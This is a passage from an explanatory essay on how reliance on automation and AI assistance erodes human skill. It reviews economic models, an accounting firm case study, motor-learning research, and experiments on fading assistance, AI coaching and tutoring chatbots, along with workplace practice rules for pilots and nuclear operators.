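Huang and Vishnoi varied the model in many ways and found two regions in each version. For example, they made the AI better at some tasks than others, let it improve over time, added random variation in how people adjusted their delegation, measured errors differently, and modeled two separate skills. The low-skill region grew when people overestimated the AI.

People who learned from the AI's answers no longer lost all their skill. If the AI's skill was 0.8 and learning from its answers was half as strong as decay, someone who delegated everything would settle at a skill of about 0.27. When the AI's results depended partly on the user's skill, beginners got less useful help and had less reason to delegate, but some skilled users became more likely to end up in the low-skill region.

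Huang and Vishnoi proved their results for the main model, but their results for several variants rest mainly on simulations. Every variant keeps the main model's assumption that people delegate more when the AI seems to do better than they do, so the variants can't be used to test whether real people behave this way. None includes people who keep overrating themselves as their skill falls, which could break the loop at its third step.

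Huang and Vishnoi acknowledge that the model is not calibrated to people. They intend it to describe general patterns, and they use invented data to show how researchers could estimate its quantities. They say it would count against the proposed loop if people began with equal skill and their early reliance made no difference to their later skill.

### A firm that decides how much skill to keep

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a firm that plans ahead, unlike anyone in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Over two periods, the firm chooses how closely to involve a worker in a task that the AI usually does better. Involving the worker lowers output now but preserves skill that the firm can use when the AI fails.

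Singh and colleagues separate the AI's capability, meaning how well it works when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. A more reliable AI needs a human replacement less often, so the firm has less reason to maintain the worker's skill. It also gives the worker fewer chances to practise taking over. The level of involvement that keeps skill steady, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

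involvement = g ÷ (g + l·f)

Here *f* is the probability that the AI fails, *g* is the rate at which skill erodes and *l* is the rate of learning. With the values of 0.3 for *g* and 0.5 for *l* that Singh and colleagues use in one illustration, the formula gives these results:

| The AI fails in | Involvement needed to keep skill steady |
|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 0.75 |
| 5% of cases | 0.92 |
| 1% of cases | 0.98 |

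Bainbridge's argument can be framed as a firm's investment decision. As failures become rarer, the firm has to involve the worker more just to keep their skill from declining, while that skill becomes less useful to the firm. The firm may therefore knowingly let the skill decline.

The result depends on how workers learn. If they learned only from watching the AI work, the involvement needed would be the same at every level of reliability. Greater reliability reduces practice only to the extent that workers get their practice from the AI's failures.

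In the simplest version of the model, workers cannot leave, and the firm invests most in the least skilled because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. When workers can change employers, they prefer jobs that build valuable skills. A firm may then invest more in the best workers to attract them, although it loses the benefit if they leave.

The two models also differ on who is most at risk. The decay term in Huang and Vishnoi's model is largest for skilled people, who have the most skill to lose, whereas in Singh and colleagues' model, skill erodes fastest among workers whose skill is furthest below the AI's. Neither team fitted its equation to measurements of real workers, so the question remains open.

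### Seven years of automated accounting

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that withdrew its automation. The firm, which they call AccComp, was in Northern Europe and had nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 it introduced software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The accountants had to work out how much value these assets lost each year, under accounting and tax rules that often differed. The software calculated this and produced reports ready for the tax office.

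AccComp had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, and one accountant was responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date. But the accountants rarely used the explanations, and one recalled losing interest during the training because the software already took care of everything. The accountants stopped checking the reports closely, although they were legally responsible for them. An accountant with 15 years at the firm was later asked whether this had worried her, and she said there had been "no danger" because the software worked.

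In 2015 managers decided to replace several systems with a single one that had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants relied on the old software. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and experienced staff found they no longer knew how to do the work. The colleague responsible for training left soon after the decision, and the accountants had to relearn the task slowly by doing it. Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the change had caused major problems for clients.

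This is useful field evidence because the firm relied on the software for years and then lost it. However, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues learned about the loss of skill from 25 interviews with 16 people, not from tests before and after. People remembering a difficult change may overestimate how well they used to do the work. Two of the accountants had also joined around the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the task, so some of the apparent skill loss involved skills they never had.

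Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the case as a vicious circle, in which reliance leads to complacency, people pay less attention to the task and their skill erodes. The interviews support that sequence fairly well, but they do not show that skill loss then led the accountants to rely on the software more. The accountants said they relied on it more because it kept giving correct results, and that would have happened even if their skills had stayed the same. The case is therefore better evidence for dependency than for the full circle.

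### When losing the skill costs nothing

Dependency may do no harm if the machine is almost always available and does the job better. Many people have become slow at mental arithmetic because they carry a calculator on their phone, and few of them suffer for it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people can do without obsolete skills, such as writing in cursive and changing gears by hand. Keeping up an unneeded skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one.

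This objection is a good answer to the claim that every loss of skill is harmful. How far it applies to a particular job depends on what happens when the machine stops, when it makes an unnoticed mistake, and when someone has to judge its work.

Suppose search software finds 85% of boats. An operator who does 5% of searches by hand stays in practice and finds 60% without the software, while one who never searches by hand finds 45%. In some rescue services, the operator also reviews pictures in which the software found no boat. Assume that the operator finds the same share of the boats the software missed as they would find by hand. The figures are invented, and the detection rates are averages.

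| | Operator stays in practice | Operator does not practise |
|---|---|---|
| Software working, no review | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Software working, operator reviews | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| Software not working | 60.0% | 45.0% |

If nobody reviews the software's work, practice helps only during outages. The rest of the time, it lowers performance by about 1.2 points, because the operator does some searches without the software, which searches better. The software would have to be unavailable in almost 8% of searches for the benefit of practice to offset that loss. Rare outages are therefore a weaker reason to practise than they seem, at least when people practise on real searches. But these averages don't show how bad a single outage could be. People in the water cannot wait for an operator to relearn how to search, whereas an accountant can spend a month relearning a task and someone whose phone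 is dead can usually wait to do a sum.

An undetected error is different because nobody knows that they need the skill. In the example, practice is worth having even if the software never stops working, because a practised operator finds more of the boats it missed. The gain is smaller if the boats that are hard for the software are also hard for people, and it disappears if the operator approves the results without looking. Sometimes it is enough to keep part of a skill. People who use a calculator may not need to be able to do long division, but they should be able to see that an answer cannot be right if a mistyped figure has made it ten times too large.

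People can sometimes judge a machine's work without having the skill themselves. A passenger who cannot read a map can still tell whether a navigation system brought them to the right address. The accountants at AccComp also had an outside check. The tax office asked fewer questions after the software arrived, which suggests that the software's reports were good. Judging is much harder when mistakes are discovered late or never. If the search software misses a boat and nobody else finds it, the operator may never learn that the boat was there.

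Even people who supervise an AI closely may not learn whether it does better than they do. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which bias in how people verify an AI's work prevents them from finding out. A person who has lost the skill is worse off, because they have no good answer of their own to compare with the machine's. They might keep delegating even if the machine got worse. This problem doesn't arise in the mental arithmetic example, because calculators rarely make mistakes and anyone can check one against another.

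## Assistance designed to keep people skilled

A person who has lost a skill will struggle to notice when the machine gets worse at it, so it is better to protect the skill while people still have it. Designers who want to do this have to measure how well people perform with the machine and also test how well the same people perform later without it.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two results in one score. In simplified form, it is:

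score = (1 − λ) × result with the machine + λ × later result without it

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose one version of the coastal search software marks every suspected boat immediately. Operators find 85% of boats with it, but only 50% by hand after a year. A second version waits until the operator has looked at the picture, and operators find 80% with it and 60% by hand. If λ is 0, the first version scores higher. If λ is 0.5, the second scores 70 and the first 67.5. They tie when λ is 1/3. No experiment can find the right λ, because it depends on how much the rescue service cares about searches in which operators work without the software.

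### The guidance hypothesis

Researchers who study how people learn movements encountered this conflict long before AI assistants existed. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments in which people practised a movement and were told afterwards how far off they had been. Frequent feedback improved performance during practice but often led to worse performance once the feedback stopped. Their explanation, the guidance hypothesis, is that feedback guides people to the right movement but also makes them depend on it, because someone who is always told the size of their error has little reason to learn to sense it.

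The hypothesis implies that good practice scores can be a bad sign, and that teachers should give less feedback as the learner improves. In 1990 Winstein and Schmidt found that people who got feedback on only half of their attempts, mostly early on, did better on a later test without feedback than people who got feedback on every attempt.

This research was about information people receive after an attempt. A machine that steers the car or supplies the answer takes over part of the attempt, so the risk of dependence is plausibly greater, but the 1984 review did not test that.

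Reducing help over time is called fading. A designer can fade help on a schedule, for example by having the search software mark boats in every picture in the first month, half the pictures in the second and none in the third. This is simple, but slow learners lose the help too early and fast ones keep it too long. The designer can instead fade help according to measured skill, so that the software stops marking boats in calm water once the operator finds 60% of them alone. Skill has to be measured on unaided attempts, because otherwise the score may include the software's contribution and the help may end too soon. The therapy robot that reduced its help when errors were small, to stop patients slacking, ran this risk because it measured errors in movements it was assisting.

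### Steering learners towards useful difficulty

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for machines that share the controls with a learner. In ordinary blended control, a car mixes the driver's commands with its own. At an assistance level of 0.8, the car supplies 80% of the mixture, so a driver can park well without knowing which movements were theirs.

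The new method changes both where the learner practises and how much help they get:

1. The program estimates how much help would change the result from each position and speed. If a novice would score 90 with help and 88 alone, the situation is too easy to teach much. If the scores would be 15 and 12, it is too hard. Scores of 80 and 45 suggest a task at the edge of the learner's ability. The program turns this gap into a "learnability" score between 0 and 1.
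2. It compares several short paths the car could take, scores each for average learnability and success at the task, and takes the first step of the best one.
3. It reduces its help where learnability is high, by multiplying the usual level by (1 − learnability). With a usual level of 0.8 and a learnability of 0.75, the car's share falls to 0.2.
4. It repeats the estimates as the learner improves, so that it stops steering them towards situations they have mastered.

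The first step is the weak point, because a large gap shows that help matters but not that the learner could ever manage without it. A computer might save a car from a skid that no human could react to in time, and the program would count that skid as a good lesson. The third step also removes help where help does the most to prevent a bad result, so safety depends on the second step avoiding paths that are too dangerous.

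Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half raced around a track and half practised parallel parking. In each group, ten people practised with the new method, ten with blended control and ten alone. Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice.

| | New method compared with blended control | New method compared with practising alone |
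|---|---|---|
| Improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Improvement in parking from an unfamiliar angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Collisions during racing practice | Few in both groups | Less than half as many |
| Collisions during parking practice | More | Less than 60% as many |

The abstract's claims of up to seven times the gain in skill and 50% fewer collisions use different comparison groups. The sevenfold gain is relative to blended control, which was the safest way to practise parking. The reduction in collisions is relative to people who practised alone. Those people improved their lap times significantly more than the new method's users did, but they improved less in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's line, perhaps because they thought only about speed.

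With ten people per group, ratios like these are very uncertain. If blended control had improved someone's parking by 2 seconds instead of 1, a sevenfold advantage would have become 3.5-fold. When people parked from the familiar angle, the advantage was not statistically clear.

The driving studies also left out the fourth step. The researchers calculated learnability beforehand from other novices' drives and kept it fixed during the one-hour session. In the parking task, the program used these estimates to choose where people began to reverse. The experiments therefore tested practice at a difficulty suited to novices in general, rather than help that faded as each person improved.

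Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but their participants were learning the skill and took the final test in the same session as the practice. The results are therefore evidence about acquiring a skill, and the researchers call for longer studies of whether people retain it.

### A coach for drone pilots

A drone-racing study, *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing help that responds to individual skill. It treats coaching as a game between two players with different goals. The learner wants to fly well now and will accept help to do so, while the coach's goal is for the learner to fly well if all help stopped at that moment.

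Nobody can directly observe a learner's skill in the middle of a lap, so the researchers trained the coach on simulated learners whose skill they knew, and rewarded it when that skill rose. These learners could improve after a success or a failure. Beginners gained most from successes, while skilled learners gained more from failures than beginners did. The study did not separately check these assumptions about how people learn.

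With real people, the coach estimated the learner's skill at each gate from how quickly they flew that segment of the course. It then set its share of the steering, giving novices more help and changing the amount sharply near the gates. Because the coach was helping people while it timed them, a fast segment could partly reflect the coach's steering.

Thirty-three people each flew 15 practice laps in a drone simulator over about 40 minutes, controlling only roll and yaw. Eleven had the adaptive coach, eleven had help that faded along a fixed curve regardless of their skill, and eleven had a copilot that changed their commands as little as it could while preventing failures. The table shows how unaided flying changed within each group, with the p-value for each change.

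| | Adaptive coach | Fixed fading | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −6.2% (p = 0.62) |
| Failures per lap | −3.52 (p < 0.001) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their coach outperformed the others, but a significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. Direct comparisons between the groups gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. The differences would be valuable if real, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

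The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of measuring skill, because the adaptive coach responded to both skill and the drone's position, while the fixed schedule responded to neither. Nobody practised without help, so some or all of the 27.9% could have come from 40 minutes of flying. In the racing study, practice alone improved lap times the most.

### Choosing what kind of advice to give

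When the task is a decision, a machine can change the type of help instead of the amount. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. An AI could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help.

The researchers first gave 142 people a largely random mixture of types of help and recorded their answers, both with help and in later unaided tests. A reinforcement learning program then used these records to learn which type of help led to the best results in each situation. One version aimed for correct answers while people had help (λ = 0) and another for correct answers in the later tests (λ = 1). Both took into account need for cognition, a personality measure of how much people like effortful thinking.

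In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed for accuracy led to more correct answers than always giving a recommendation with an explanation, largely because it withheld assistance when the AI was wrong. But the researchers had told the program when the AI was wrong, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, so the gain would probably be smaller.

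Support designed to improve learning mostly failed to do so. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version (p = 0.02), but no more than with the standard recommendation and explanation. In the second, larger experiment, learning did not differ significantly overall among the six kinds of support.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21. They also suspect that none of the four types of help taught people reliably, in which case even choosing perfectly among them could achieve little. The explanations gave facts about exercise, for example that pilates improves flexibility, but not how to weigh one goal against another.

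Withholding the answer did help in one narrower comparison, where people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations (p = 0.04). But they were also more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong, so help that makes people think does not necessarily make them sceptical. Offering help on request has a different problem, because these people asked for it only 21% of the time in the first set of records, compared with 52% for the others.

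### Answers and hints in a mathematics class

The largest of these tests, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and they then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

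During practice, some classes had only books and notes, some had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a guided tutor based on the same model. The researchers gave the tutor the solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
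| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools successful. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper on the trial by Bastani and colleagues, estimates the chatbot's effect on exam scores at −0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard error 0.022). Students without AI averaged 0.321, so the loss is plausibly between about 3% and 30%. Allowing for the small number of classes could widen that range. For the tutor, the plausible range runs from about 9% worse to 7% better. The tutor avoided the chatbot's apparent harm, but although students did far better in practice with it, they showed no detectable gain when working alone.

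When the researchers tested the chatbot, it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly, so it might have harmed learning by teaching mistakes. But exam scores did not fall significantly further on topics where it made more errors of logic. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests they used the chatbot to avoid the work. The trial can't show which of the tutor's safeguards mattered, because the tutor was given both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints.

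Students also misjudged the effects. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Users' own reports of what they learned are therefore a poor substitute for an unaided test. The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial does not show what students remembered weeks later.

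Two studies from 2026 looked at how people use AI help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi and Zou, 2026) analysed conversations in two problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. People who put their own reasoning into words later did better alone, while those who asked for solutions did worse. People also did better alone when the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse when it had supplied the next move. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a period with AI, and linked smaller improvements to help that replaced people's own reasoning.

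Both studies are consistent with the school trial, but they report correlations. People who are struggling may ask for more solutions, in which case they would have done worse later whatever the assistant told them. To rule this out, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to get either explanations or moves.

### Manual practice at work

Most employers that want to preserve a skill schedule practice, on the job or in a simulator, rather than use a learning machine.

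Since 2019, federal rules have required US airlines to train their pilots in a simulator on several hand-flown tasks, including instrument departures and arrivals and flying without reliable airspeed. Hand-flying on ordinary flights is encouraged but not required. In a 2013 safety notice, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, for example when workload is low. Bastani and colleagues describe the FAA as recommending that pilots minimise their use of the autopilot, which is stronger than the advice in this notice.

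Flying by hand on quiet flights and practising in a simulator complement each other. Quiet flights are the safest ones to fly by hand, but they exercise the easy part of the skill. A simulator can present failures that would be too dangerous to create with passengers on board. Neither necessarily exercises the navigation that Casner's pilots had so much trouble with.

In nuclear power, NuScale planned to have its operators occasionally do normally automated tasks by hand to prevent skill loss, according to O'Hara and Higgins. This was the plan at the time of a 2016 visit, before the company had finished the design. O'Hara and Higgins give no schedule and no test of whether the plan would work, and their review is not regulatory guidance.

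NuScale also intended to keep operators involved in everyday automated work. The automation would start up a reactor in stages, with operators checking each stage before they began the next. It would also recommend changes to the boron concentration, which operators could accept, alter or reject. These checks exercise judgement, but an operator who approves a recommendation gets no practice in working one out. Operators could also struggle to find time for manual work, because six of them might run as many as twelve reactors, and the design relied on automation to keep their workload manageable.

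There is little evidence on how much practice any of these jobs needs, so practice intervals rest mostly on professional judgement. The 1996 reallocation study did not follow people beyond a single experiment. To set a schedule based on evidence, an employer would need to assign people at random to different amounts of practice and test them unaided some months later. An airline might find that one simulator session every three months preserves as much skill as one a month.

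### What practice costs

The most obvious drawback is lower output now, as when the coastal search operator practises on real pictures without the software. To reduce this loss, the operator can search each picture first and see the software's marks afterwards, which takes longer but still lets the software catch what they missed. Or they can practise on recorded pictures for an hour a week, which takes 2.5% of a 40-hour week but puts no lives at risk. The service can also fill that hour with difficult sightings and record the operator's score as a measure of unaided skill.

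Practice on the real task also carries risks, often for people other than the learner. In the parking study, people who got less help had more collisions, which were harmless in a simulator but could hurt other people on a real street. Gradually reducing help during live work therefore suits tasks in which mistakes are small and reversible, such as drafting a report that a colleague will check. Learners of dangerous tasks need either a simulator or a supervisor who can take over in time.

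The hardest drawback to estimate is the time people may spend on skills they will never need. A system that protects a skill has to test it, and designers must choose the test years before they know what the job will require. If they choose lap time, they may get drivers who are fast but not smooth, as happened when people in the racing study practised alone. A rescue service could spend ten years keeping its operators good at finding boats by eye, then find that it needed people who could recognise the software's mistakes.

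Employers can limit wasted practice by identifying the situations in which people would have to act without the machine, then prioritizing the skills they would have no time to relearn. For other skills, good instructions and a colleague who remembers the method may be enough. Employers should review these priorities whenever the software changes, since an update can make one skill obsolete and another essential.
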